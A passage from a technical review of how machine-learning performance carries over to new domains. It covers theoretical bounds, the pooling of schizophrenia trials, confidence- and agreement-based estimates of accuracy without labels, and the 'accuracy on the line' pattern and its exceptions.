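up to a constant factor, where d is the shattering dimension. They also prove that no method can in general guarantee a share below about (d + log(1/δ))/k. Apart from the logarithms, then, the number of domains needed is proportional to d, and halving the share of failures takes twice as many domains. More items make the measured errors in the training domains more accurate, but they can't make up for missing domains.

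The lower limit would not hold for a developer who already knew what every symbol meant, because that developer could use the rule with all the symbols without seeing any hospital. Dwork and colleagues therefore add domains that mix easy cases with cases whose labels are reversed. A symbol may then mean either "ill" or "healthy", and the developer has to see the hospital to find out which. Their lower limit also applies to a slightly stricter error threshold than the upper one.

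The shattering dimension can be small even for a complicated class of models. If a thousand hospitals fall into five groups, and every rule has nearly the same error at every hospital in a group, the dimension is at most five. The dimension also can't exceed a constant times V log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension, the largest number of individual items that the class can label in every possible way. Any class that developers can learn reliably in one domain is therefore also learnable across domains, provided a rule with the required margin exists.

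Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) prove in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* that, for models that output a set of possible answers, linear rules with two or more input variables can shatter any number of domains. No number of training domains can therefore give a guarantee covering all such rules and all possible domains. This result is compatible with the bound of V log(1/α), despite appearing to contradict it, because Tsibulsky and colleagues require no margin between passing and failing, and the bound grows without limit as α approaches zero. They get a finite number of domains by restricting the family of domains, for example to those where the inputs for each answer follow normal distributions of the same shape.

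These results don't give a developer a number to plan with, because the shattering dimension is generally hard to calculate, the upper limit has an unspecified constant, and nobody can confirm from the training domains alone that a rule exists that works in every domain.

### A bound that shrinks with total items

In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) bounds the average amount by which a model's error in new domains exceeds the best achievable error there. The bound seems to depend mainly on the total number of items. One term shrinks as √(km) grows, another shrinks as m grows, and a third is proportional to the average distance between the studied and new distributions.

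This distance is unknown, and adding items or domains doesn't necessarily reduce it. In Zheng's numerical example, it adds 0.42 to the error bound regardless of how much data the developer collects. Li and colleagues treat domains as random draws, so the difference between studied and new domains shrinks as k grows. Zheng doesn't assume this, so the difference remains a separate term in the bound. The faster shrinking with km therefore doesn't show that more items can replace more domains.

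The term with m implies that, for a given accuracy, the required number of items per domain falls as the number of domains rises, but only down to a minimum. With one set of illustrative values, the formula requires about 470 items in each of ten domains, about 140 in each of a hundred, and never fewer than 100. When measuring a finished model, by contrast, one item from each of many domains gives a good estimate of the mean. Zheng has not tested the formula in experiments.

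### Five antipsychotic trials

Even when a bound holds, it limits only the gap between error in studied domains and error in new ones. More training domains can close that gap without producing a useful model. In a well-known case from psychiatry, pooling domains didn't help.

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tried to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks of a drug trial. They used five international trials that compared an antipsychotic with a placebo and measured symptoms on the same scale. Two trials had adults with chronic illness, and the other three had adults in a first episode, older adults and teenagers. The data covered 1,513 patients and 217 predictors, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests. They mainly used the elastic net, a form of regression that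 reduces the weights of weak predictors, some of them to zero.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of remitting patients and the share of non-remitting patients that the model identifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same patients as in training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
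| Trained on one trial, tested on another | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Training on four trials instead of one increased the number of both domains and patients, but the mean stayed at 0.54. Other definitions of improvement and another learning method gave the same pattern. Chekroud (2018) described an earlier analysis with the same pattern, using five trials and 125 predictors, in *Why Validation Matters*.

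The drop from 0.72 to 0.54 exaggerates the effect of changing trials, though, because two thirds of it appeared when the models were tested on new patients from the same trial. The models were not very accurate even on those patients, so their accuracy had little room to fall in other trials.

Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. The trials may have enrolled patients who were too different, although the models also did badly between the most similar trials. The data may have lacked important predictors, such as patients' social circumstances or the course of their symptoms over time. Outcomes may also depend on features of the trial, such as how it recruited and treated patients. These are the same for every patient in a trial, so a model trained on one trial can't learn their effect. Pooling four trials provides only four examples of such features, however many patients each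 trial has.

### Replies and later studies

In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) blame the number of predictors instead. They obtained 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same data archive, including the original five, with four- or five-week outcomes for 4,634 patients. They kept only 33 predictors: 30 symptom ratings, age, sex and whether the patient received the drug.

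A reanalysis drew training and test patients at random from all 18 trials, in the same numbers as the original study, to rule out differences between trials as the cause of the original result. With 33 predictors, balanced accuracy averaged 0.58 for the elastic net and 0.61 for random forests. Adding randomly generated predictors to match the original totals lowered these figures to 0.54 and 0.53. Too many useless predictors could therefore produce the original result even if the trials were all alike. This fits the advice to use simpler models when there are few training domains.

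It doesn't prove that this happened. The small test sets made the expected ranges so wide that all five of the original elastic-net results fell within them, both with and without the useless predictors. Hieronymus and colleagues accept that differences between trials may have contributed.

One result comes closest to showing that more pooled data helped. A combination of five learning methods had a balanced accuracy of 0.60 when trained on 384 patients and 0.63 when trained on 4,384. On three other trials that supplied no training data, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.68. When the researchers held out each of the 18 trials in turn, 16 of the results were within the range expected for randomly chosen patients.

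This gain came from more patients, not more trials, because even the small training sets were drawn at random from all 18 trials. Training on 17 trials instead of four may explain why the results were better than in the original study, but so may using fewer predictors and different methods. To measure what extra trials add, researchers would have to vary the number of trials while keeping the predictors and the number of patients the same. The three further trials also had no placebo group and fewer dropouts, so they may have been easier to predict.

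Other models have transferred without a large pool of trials. Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, trained one model on 594 people with established schizophrenia and another on 323 people in a first episode of psychosis, then tested each on the other group. Balanced accuracy in predicting remission after three months was 0.64 and 0.66, compared with 0.69 and 0.62 within the training groups. Zhukovsky, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Treatment Outcome Prediction Across Antidepressant Treatment Trials in Depression*, used clinical data and brain scans and also found substantial transfer between two trials with a total of 363 patients.

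Results for a new site within one study tend to be better, since the sites share a protocol. In *Individualized prediction of three- and six-year outcomes of psychosis*, leaving out each of four sites in turn lowered accuracy by only 2.3% on average, although balanced accuracy at individual sites ranged from 53% to 70%.

Part of the success in predicting remission may be trivial, because patients whose symptoms are mild at the start need less improvement to count as remitted. Hieronymus and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have picked this up. The results of Coutts and colleagues also suggest this. Their predictions of symptom severity after three months had correlations of 0.40 and 0.58 with the actual values in the other group. For the percentage change in symptoms, which is closer to what a doctor choosing a treatment wants to know, the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.14.

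## New domains unlike the studied ones

Testers rarely draw their studied domains at random from the population they care about. They use the hospitals that respond to them, or the languages that already have labelled data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) note in *A theory of learning from different domains* that labelled text usually comes from a few genres because of availability, cost and the goals of particular projects. Developers also tend to test a model in the kind of setting they built it for, and to fix the failures they find there.

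This usually makes the forecast too optimistic. Suppose that half of all hospitals have an error rate of 4% and half have 10%, so the average is 7%. If the better half are three times as likely to volunteer, the average over studied hospitals is 5.5%. The between-domain spread also falls, from 3.0 points to 2.6, so a prediction interval is both too low and slightly too narrow. Testing more volunteers makes the 5.5% more precise but doesn't move it towards 7%. (A tester could allow for this mismatch with the factor Γ, here 2, but only by knowing or guessing its size.)

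The bias can also go the other way. Koh and colleagues chose datasets because models did badly on them, so a forecast from those datasets would probably overestimate the error in an ordinary new domain.

Domains also change after testing. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares user prompts to language models before and after release, and finds significant shifts over time, between user groups and between places.

 

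### A bound with one term that needs new labels

Ben-David and colleagues limit the error in a new domain without assuming that it comes from the same population as the studied one. For every rule h in a class of rules,

ε_new(h) ≤ ε_studied(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_studied(h) and ε_new(h) are the rule's error rates in the two domains.

The divergence d measures how much the studied and new inputs differ in ways that change how often rules of this class disagree. If two rules disagree on 10% of the studied inputs and 40% of the new ones, the difference for that pair is 0.30. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs.

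The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error in the studied domain and error in the new domain that any single rule in the class achieves. If no rule works well in both domains, λ is large.

The proof compares h with this best joint rule, h*. In the new domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often in the new domain than in the studied one. In the studied domain, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so at most ε_studied(h) + ε_studied(h*) of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound, because the errors of h* in the two domains sum to λ.

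Testers can measure ε_studied from the labels they have. They can estimate d from unlabelled inputs by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart, since domains that are easy to separate have a large divergence. But λ includes the error of h* in the new domain, and measuring that error requires labels from that domain, so researchers usually assume that λ is small.

The earlier example of scans with shadows shows how much depends on this assumption. The model labels patients ill if their scan shows a shadow, and is wrong for 10% of patients at the studied hospital. Shadows appear on 26% of scans there and on 50% at the new hospital. A single yes-or-no input allows only four rules, and ½d is 50% − 26%, or 24 percentage points.

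| What has changed at the new hospital | λ | Bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs | 27% | 61% | 17% |
| Only the frequency of illness | 20% | 54% | 10% |
| All patients with shadows are healthy and all others are ill | 70% | 104% | 100% |

Testers can calculate the first two terms, which add up to 34%, but they can't tell which λ to add because the unlabelled scans are the same in every row. The 34% alone isn't an upper limit, since the actual error in the last row is higher. In the other two rows, the full bound is far above the actual error.

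### Two worlds with the same data

A simpler example shows that no other calculation can avoid this problem. At each of two hospitals, half of the scans show a shadow. At the studied hospital, the patients with shadows are exactly the ill ones, and the model has learned this rule. The same is true at the new hospital in world A, but in world B the patients with shadows there are exactly the healthy ones.

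The testers have the same labelled and unlabelled scans in both worlds, so any method gives the same estimate in both. The model's actual error at the new hospital is 0% in world A and 100% in world B. An estimate of 50% is wrong by 50 points in each world, and any other estimate is wrong by more in one of them. The studied error and the divergence are zero in both worlds, so the worlds differ only in λ, which is 0 in world A and 1 in world B.

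Garg and colleagues showed that an added assumption is necessary, and it has to rule out one of the two worlds. Assuming covariate shift rules out world B, provided that every kind of new input also occurs in the studied domain. Testers can then weight each studied item by how much more common its input is in the new domain. Assuming label shift also rules out world B, and the weights then depend on how much more common each answer is in the new domain.

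But no single method is right under both. In the shadow example, they gave different error rates for the same scans, so testers need outside knowledge to choose between them.

According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), a learner's error in the new domain can exceed 50% even when covariate shift holds and the divergence between the two domains is small. Training a good model for the new domain also requires a small λ, which is the lowest combined error that any single model in the hypothesis class can achieve on the two domains.

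### Estimates from the model's confidence

Other methods make an assumption about the model instead, namely that it is calibrated. Most classifiers give each possible answer a probability, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the items where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other confidence level. Its average confidence therefore equals its accuracy, so testers could estimate its error from unlabelled inputs alone.

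Models are rarely calibrated in a new domain, and their confidence tends to fall less than their accuracy. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, by Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, therefore predicts error from the change in average confidence between the two domains. The simplest version adds the drop in average confidence to the error in the studied domain.

Garg and colleagues estimate error in a new domain with a confidence threshold. They set the threshold so that the share of studied items with confidence below it equals the error rate on those items. The estimated error is the share of new items with confidence below the same threshold.

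Suppose testers have ten items from each domain, and the model got two of the studied ones wrong.

| Domain | Confidence on each item (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Studied | 99, 98, 97, 95, 93, 90, 85, 76, 74, 60 | 86.7 |
| New | 98, 96, 92, 90, 84, 78, 72, 70, 64, 56 | 80.0 |

Average confidence on the new items gives an estimated error of 20%. That confidence is 6.7 points lower than on the studied items, and adding the difference to the studied error of 20% gives a second estimate of 26.7%. The third estimate uses a confidence threshold of 75%, because two studied items fall below it and the model made two errors on the studied items, though not necessarily on those two. Four new items fall below the threshold, so the third estimate is 40%. Without labels for the new items, nobody can tell which estimate is closest to the true error.

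Guillory and colleagues tested 12 image classifiers on six new collections of images, including sketches and video frames. Predicting that accuracy would stay the same was off by 23 points on average. Using average confidence as the predicted accuracy was off by 9.2 points, and assuming accuracy changed by as much as confidence did was off by 7.2. A regression that predicted the change in accuracy from the change in confidence, fitted on artificially corrupted images, reduced the error to 5.0 points.

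The threshold did better still in tests by Garg and colleagues, with typical errors below 6 points on most datasets. It did worse when the new domain contained unfamiliar members of familiar categories, such as a dog breed missing from the training data. On four such datasets, the best version's average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points.

All three methods fail when a model is confidently wrong. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) found that accuracy on unfamiliar subtypes fell by 29 to 40 points on three datasets, while confidence fell by at most 16. Using the simple change in confidence as the estimate would have understated each drop by at least 13 points. Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which is harder to correct than uniform overconfidence. The regression by Guillory and colleagues was off by 39 points on a set of photographs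 that researchers had chosen because a classifier got them wrong.

Misleading cues are another cause of failure. A model might learn to recognise illness from the mark of a portable scanner that one hospital uses mainly for its sickest patients. Garg and colleagues prove that their threshold method estimates error correctly in a simple two-feature model when the strength of such a cue changes. The proof requires the other feature, which determines the true label, to keep the same distribution within each class, and this may not hold in real data. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of many estimation methods, reports that current methods failed on datasets where subgroups differed in a strong misleading cue.

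### Agreement between models

Testers can also compare several models trained for the same task. The simplest way is to train one network twice from different random starting points and use the share of new items on which the two versions disagree as the estimated error. This can't detect mistakes that both versions make. In tests by Garg and colleagues on unfamiliar subtypes, the estimate was off by 21 to 30 points.

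Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement to estimate how accuracy changes between domains. They need at least three networks, labelled items from the studied domain and unlabelled items from the new one. For each pair of networks, they measure how often the two give the same answer in each domain. They then fit a line:

Φ⁻¹(agreement in new domain) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement in studied domain) + b

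Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and it stretches the scale near 0 and 1. When the agreement rates of pairs of networks fall close to a line, the accuracies of individual networks usually fall close to nearly the same line, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Testers can therefore estimate a network's accuracy in the new domain by putting its accuracy in the studied domain into the formula in place of agreement.

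For photographs with artificial fog, the fitted values were a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. For a network with 95% accuracy on clear photographs, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, so the formula gives 1.192, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.3%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

A refined version of the method had an average error of 0.3 to 3.9 points on eight datasets where agreement followed a line, and about 5 points on the WILDS hospital and wildlife camera datasets, where it did not. The confidence threshold method was off by about 12 points on both WILDS datasets. Testers can check for a line without new labels, so they have some warning when the estimate may be poor.

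But the warning isn't always reliable. In the two-world example, all networks trained at the studied hospital would learn the same rule and agree on every scan in both worlds, so testers would estimate an error of 0%, even in world B. The method also requires the line for agreement to match the line for accuracy, a regularity specific to neural networks. The two lines differ for random forests and several other kinds of model.

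Large pretrained models pose a further difficulty. Developers usually adapt them with only a little extra training, so the resulting versions may be too similar to produce the pattern. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that randomizing the starting values of the final layer was the only way of varying a single pretrained model that reliably produced the pattern. Combining models pretrained on different data could also work.

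*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more broadly trained model as a reference to estimate how well a model performs in a new domain. The method combines the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one, and measures how often the tested model agrees with the result. It improved on earlier methods across a range of datasets, but it can't detect errors that both models share.

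### Predicting the drop from the size of the shift

With several studied domains, testers can learn how much accuracy usually falls for a given amount of shift between domains. Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, did this for models that judge whether a review is positive. Their reviews covered 23 domains: 21 categories of Amazon products, plus films and local businesses. For a model trained in one domain, they measured the shift to each other domain and the resulting drop in accuracy, then fitted a line relating the two. They could then use the line to find the expected drop in a further domain, needing only unlabelled reviews from it to measure the shift.

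One measure of shift was how well a classifier could tell the two domains apart, which estimates the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The best version applied this classifier to the model's internal representation of the text. Its predictions of the performance drop were off by 2.2 points on average and 4.6 at most. Always predicting the average drop was off by 5.2 points, so using the measured shift cut the error by more than half. Three labelled domains were enough for acceptable results. In a second task, labelling parts of speech, measuring the shift helped little because predicting the average drop was already accurate to about 1 point.

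Irrelevant differences between domains can make this method fail. Elsahar and Gallé began every review with a word that identified its domain but had no bearing on whether the review was positive. The classifier could then separate any two domains perfectly, so predictions based on its success were no better than guessing the average drop. Using the internal representation didn't help much, except in deeper networks. Predictions from the change in confidence remained accurate, with an average error of 2.8 points.

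The line also has to be fitted on shifts that resemble the new one. When Guillory and colleagues fitted regressions on some kinds of artificial corruption, one standard distance between image distributions predicted accuracy under other kinds to within 3.9 points. On real changes of dataset, the same distance did worse than plain average confidence. *Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift* (Maggio, Bouvier and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2022) likewise found that, on ten tabular datasets, predictors built on measures of shift did not generalise to unseen domains. Models trained to predict individual errors did consistently better.

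Most of these methods produce a single estimate. *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance* (Elder, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) trains an additional model to put a range around that estimate. This model also learns from known shifts, so its range could be too narrow for a new kind of shift.

### How these methods do now

The older methods still work in some settings. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), the confidence-threshold method was off by 3.2 points on a heart-imaging task with artificial shifts, while the change-in-confidence method was off by 14.4. Adjusting confidence separately for each class reduced the change-in-confidence method's error to 5.1 points.

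Confidence methods have done much worse on language models. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested them on models that turn questions into database queries. Estimates based on the change in confidence were off by 15.9 points on average, and those based on the threshold by 17.7. Both methods systematically overestimated accuracy. The errors were about as large for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models from late 2025. The results for these three models are not a full test of the methods, because the models gave only text and the researchers had to replace their internal signals with features from another model.

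Pham and colleagues' method was off by only 3.7 points, or 4.7 for models that gave only text. It is a more elaborate regression of accuracy on measured shift, trained on the results of many reference models on thousands of artificial test sets. To apply it to a new model, testers first run that model on some labelled test sets. They need no labels from the new domain, but they must assume that its shift resembles the shifts in the training collection.

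Agreement among a language model's repeated answers is a weak guide to whether they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) asked models the same question repeatedly and measured how many answers matched the most common one. The rank correlation between this agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The most consistent leading models were overconfident without being more accurate. Confident errors also recurred across models from different companies, so asking a second company's model doesn't provide an independent check.

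Agreement can still improve confidence scores. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a method based on agreement reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy in new languages from 14 points to 8. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than this gap, so using it to predict accuracy would have given an average error of at most 8 points across the models and languages tested.

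Many developers have a language model grade the answers. If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and it accepts 69% of all answers in a new domain, the true accuracy is (0.69 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 70%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this kind of correction, unlike most other estimators, stays unbiased when the tested model's accuracy differs between domains. But it requires the judge's error rates to stay the same. This is the label-shift assumption applied to the judge, and it may not hold, because a domain that is hard for the tested model may well be hard for the judge too.

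A user may only need to know which domains a model is likely to handle worst. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained or prompted a second model to predict the first model's errors, then ranked domains by the number of predicted errors. They tested this on offensive tweets from 15 American cities and reviews from 15 categories of Amazon products. For the cities, the best error predictor, Gemma-3-12B, had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with the true order. For the reviews, its correlation was about zero, and the best predictor, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 0.39.

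Ranking probably failed for product categories mainly because accuracy hardly varied between them. Its standard deviation was 1.5 points, compared with 2.8 between cities. With at most 3,000 reviews per category, sampling noise alone would have a standard deviation of at least 0.8 points, so even the "true" order was partly random. Because the categories differed so little, ranking them wrongly would also do less harm than ranking cities wrongly. Still, with a correlation of 0.64, a city with low accuracy could easily be predicted to have high accuracy, and users couldn't have known in advance which error predictor would do best.

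### What a few labels from the new domain add

In the two-world example, a single diagnosis from the new hospital would show which world the testers are in. In less extreme cases, a small random sample of labelled items still helps a lot.

In the ten-domain example, the forecast for an eleventh domain was 6%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Labelling n items from that domain gives a second estimate, with a variance of about 6 × 94/n. Partial pooling combines the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

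| Labelled items from the new domain | Standard deviation, labels alone | Standard deviation, labels and forecast combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 5.3 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 3.4 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 1.7 points | 1.5 points |

The forecast uses 2,000 labelled items from ten domains, but it gives only about as much information about the eleventh as 36 labelled items from that domain would, since 564/36 is about 15.5, the forecast's variance. Even with an unlimited number of studied domains, the equivalent would be only about 41 items, because adding domains does not reduce τ.

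The combined column assumes that the new domain comes from the same population as the studied domains. If the testers label 50 items and find 10 errors, combining this result with the forecast gives an estimate of about 14%. If they have reason to think the new domain is different, they should use the new labels alone, which give an estimate of 20% and a 95% interval from 11% to 33%. That interval is wide, but it doesn't depend on how anyone chose the studied domains. It does require a random sample of items, and items that come in groups, such as several scans per patient, provide less information than the same number of independent items.

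The same arithmetic shows how many labels a label-free estimate is worth. If the true error rate is 20%, an estimate that is typically off by 3 points is as accurate as one from about 110 labelled items. An estimate that is off by 16 points, as the confidence methods were on database queries, is only as accurate as one from four. Testers facing a new kind of shift don't know whether their estimate is close or far off, but they can check by labelling 50 or 100 items.

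New labels can also help to train the model. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that gives weight α to errors on new items and 1 − α to errors on studied ones. The weighted error then differs from the true error in the new domain by at most

(1 − α)(½d + λ)

Raising α reduces the effect of the unknown λ but makes the result depend more on a small, noisy sample. The best α is therefore higher when the domains are further apart or there are more labels from the new domain. In experiments on classifying reviews, intermediate weights did better than using either domain alone or weighting every item equally.

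## Whether better scores in studied domains mean better scores in new ones

Developers and buyers often have to choose between models tested in the same studied domains, and they need to know whether the model that did best there is also likely to do best in a new domain. For image classifiers it usually does, and the relation is often so regular that researchers call it "accuracy on the line."

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) documented the pattern with more than 3,000 models. They followed three steps for each pair of domains.

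1. Train many models on data from the studied domain, varying the type of model, its settings and the amount of data.
2. Test every model on fresh items from the studied domain and on items from the new one.
3. Plot each model as a point, with its accuracy in the studied domain on one axis and its accuracy in the new domain on the other.

Before plotting, they applied the probit transformation (Φ⁻¹) to both accuracies. They measured how well a straight line fit using R², the share of the variation in new-domain scores that the line accounts for.

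| Studied domain | New domain | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) | A re-creation of its test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | A re-creation of its test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Other cameras | 0.881 |
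| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with random noise | 0.44 |
| Tissue samples from three hospitals | Samples from another hospital | 0.40 |

Where the fit was close, nearest-neighbour methods and deep networks mostly shared one line. Changing a model's settings, training it longer or giving it more data from the studied domain moved it only along that line. Pretraining on other data sometimes moved models off it. For wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so a line fitted to one kind of model can give wrong predictions for another.

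The tissue samples are the clearest exception. Models that were 95% accurate at the studied hospitals were anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate at the new one. Training each model ten times and averaging the results left R² at 0.39. Stopping training when accuracy peaked on held-out items from the studied hospitals raised it to 0.77, though Miller and colleagues leave open why.

### Predicting a further model's score

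Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, had earlier re-created the ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Their published results make it possible to try a prediction. AlexNet, an early deep network, had an accuracy of 56.5% on the original test set and 44.0% on the new one. PNASNet, the best model on the original set, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The line through these two points is

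Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = 0.94 × Φ⁻¹(studied accuracy) − 0.305

A third network, ResNet-152, had an accuracy of 78.3% on the original set. Φ⁻¹(0.783) is 0.782, so the formula gives 0.431, which corresponds to an accuracy of 66.7%. The actual accuracy was 67.0%. A prediction of no change would have been off by 11.3 points. The line is about as accurate for other models.

| Model | Original test set | Predicted for the new set | Actual |
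|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 82.5% | 71.7% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 62.0% | 61.9% |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

The method in the last row predates deep networks. Recht and colleagues also fitted a line to the untransformed accuracies of all their models, and that line predicts only 18.8% for this method. The transformation therefore matters most for models whose accuracy is far from the rest.

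The best models can rank differently on the two sets even when the fit is close over such a wide range of models. PNASNet ranked first on the original set but third on the new one, and NASNet rose from fourth to first, although both had a rounded accuracy of 72.2% on the new set.

### Why the points might form a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model, which they don't claim is the true explanation. Suppose each image has a difficulty d and each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − d). If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean a and standard deviation b, the classifier's overall accuracy is

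Φ((s − a)/√(1 + b²))

After the probit transformation, accuracy is a linear function of skill in each domain, so plotting the two accuracies against each other gives a straight line. Harder images in the new domain lower the line, and a different spread of difficulty changes its slope. The argument depends on a single skill value being enough to describe each classifier in both domains.

Miller and colleagues derive a line in another way, from a model in which the two classes are clouds of points in a space with many features and the new domain moves the clouds in a random direction. With thousands of features, a random direction is almost perpendicular to whatever combination of features a classifier uses, so the move has little effect on any classifier. Departures from the line shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of features. The result no longer holds if the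 shift changes features that some classifiers rely on, as happens in most of the known exceptions.

### What the line does not predict

The line describes how models differ within one new domain, so even an R² of 0.99 does not limit the spread τ in a single model's performance across domains.

In another experiment, Recht and colleagues assembled three new ImageNet test sets from one pool of photographs and removed wrongly labelled images from each. The sets differed in how often paid annotators had selected the photographs as examples of their category. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the set with the most often selected photographs, 3.2 points lower on the second and 11.8 points lower on the third. On each set, a straight line fitted the results well, but nobody could have found the line's height, which determines the error, from the original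 results alone.

A forecaster can therefore use the line only if someone has tested other models in the new domain. Baek and colleagues' method avoids this requirement by estimating the line from agreement between models, with the risks described earlier. In the ten-domain example, if the eleventh hospital has published results for three older models, a vendor could use them to predict its own new model's error there. If the hospital has tested no models, the forecast is still 6%, with the same wide range.

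Even with such results, the prediction saves little work if the vendor can run the new model on the labelled items. It is more useful when the items are confidential. The line is mainly useful in practice for choosing a model. If similar shifts have shown a rising line before, users can pick the model with the best score in the studied domain without knowing how far its accuracy will fall in the new one.

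### When a better score goes with a worse one

A misleading cue can make models that score better in a studied domain score worse in a new one. Suppose that at a studied hospital, the mark of a portable scanner correctly indicates whether a patient is ill in 95% of cases, and a shadow on the scan does so in 85%. At a new hospital, the mark is right in only 50% of cases and the shadow still in 85%. A model that follows the mark on a share p of scans, chosen at random, and the shadow on the rest has an accuracy of 85 + 10p percent at the studied hospital and 85 − 35p percent at the new one. As p rises, the model loses 3.5 points of accuracy at the new hospital for each point it gains at the studied one.

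Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for such cases in the tissue samples where Miller and colleagues had found a weak fit. They took ten copies of one network, each pretrained from a different random starting point, and retrained only the final layer. They used ten restarts per copy and ten training lengths, from one to ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 ordinary classifiers. They also trained 24,000 classifiers with a method that pushes models to rely on different features.

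Within nearly every pretrained copy, longer training went with higher accuracy at the studied hospitals and lower accuracy at the new one. The differences between ordinary classifiers were small and sometimes hard to see. The deliberately varied classifiers covered a much wider range. Among them, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the studied hospitals and then fell, as if training helped at all the hospitals up to a point and then only at the studied ones.

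Teney and colleagues argue that the way earlier researchers chose models led them to miss cases where accuracy in the new domain falls as accuracy in the studied domain rises. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers with ten passes of training and plotted all ten pretrained copies together, the falling trends disappeared. The plot showed a vertical band of models with similar accuracy in the studied domain and very different accuracy in the new one. Researchers who keep only models with excellent scores in the studied domain can't find those that score somewhat lower there but better elsewhere.

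Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets. In one of these, models sort abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subjects. This is a realistic case because the new domain is a later period. Another, with pictures of birds, is less informative about ordinary shifts because its designers deliberately reversed the link between bird and background. The results show that better scores in a studied domain don't always mean better scores in a new one, even on real data, but Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse correlations are.

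Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the correlation between accuracy in studied domains and accuracy in new ones. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) used satellite images in which the region was artificially linked to the type of building or land use. They corrupted each training label with a probability of 0.5, trained more than 400 networks, and tested them on images without that link. Among networks that had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy in the studied domain tended to have lower accuracy in the new one. The correlation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker for networks that had not fitted all the corrupted labels, for example because the researchers had stopped training early.

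A network can memorise a wrong label only by using details unrelated to the right answer. Relying on these details does little harm in the studied domain, but they can change in a new one. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a shift in irrelevant features has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−Γ) of making a linear classifier wrong on an item it used to get right. Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and at Γ = 3 the probability is at least 95%. In their simulations with noisy labels, more training data raised accuracy in the studied domain and lowered it in the new one.

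In these experiments, the reversal required both misleading cues and wrong labels. A noise level of one half is also far above what most developers would accept. The result is therefore a warning mainly for people who train a model to perfect accuracy on carelessly labelled data.

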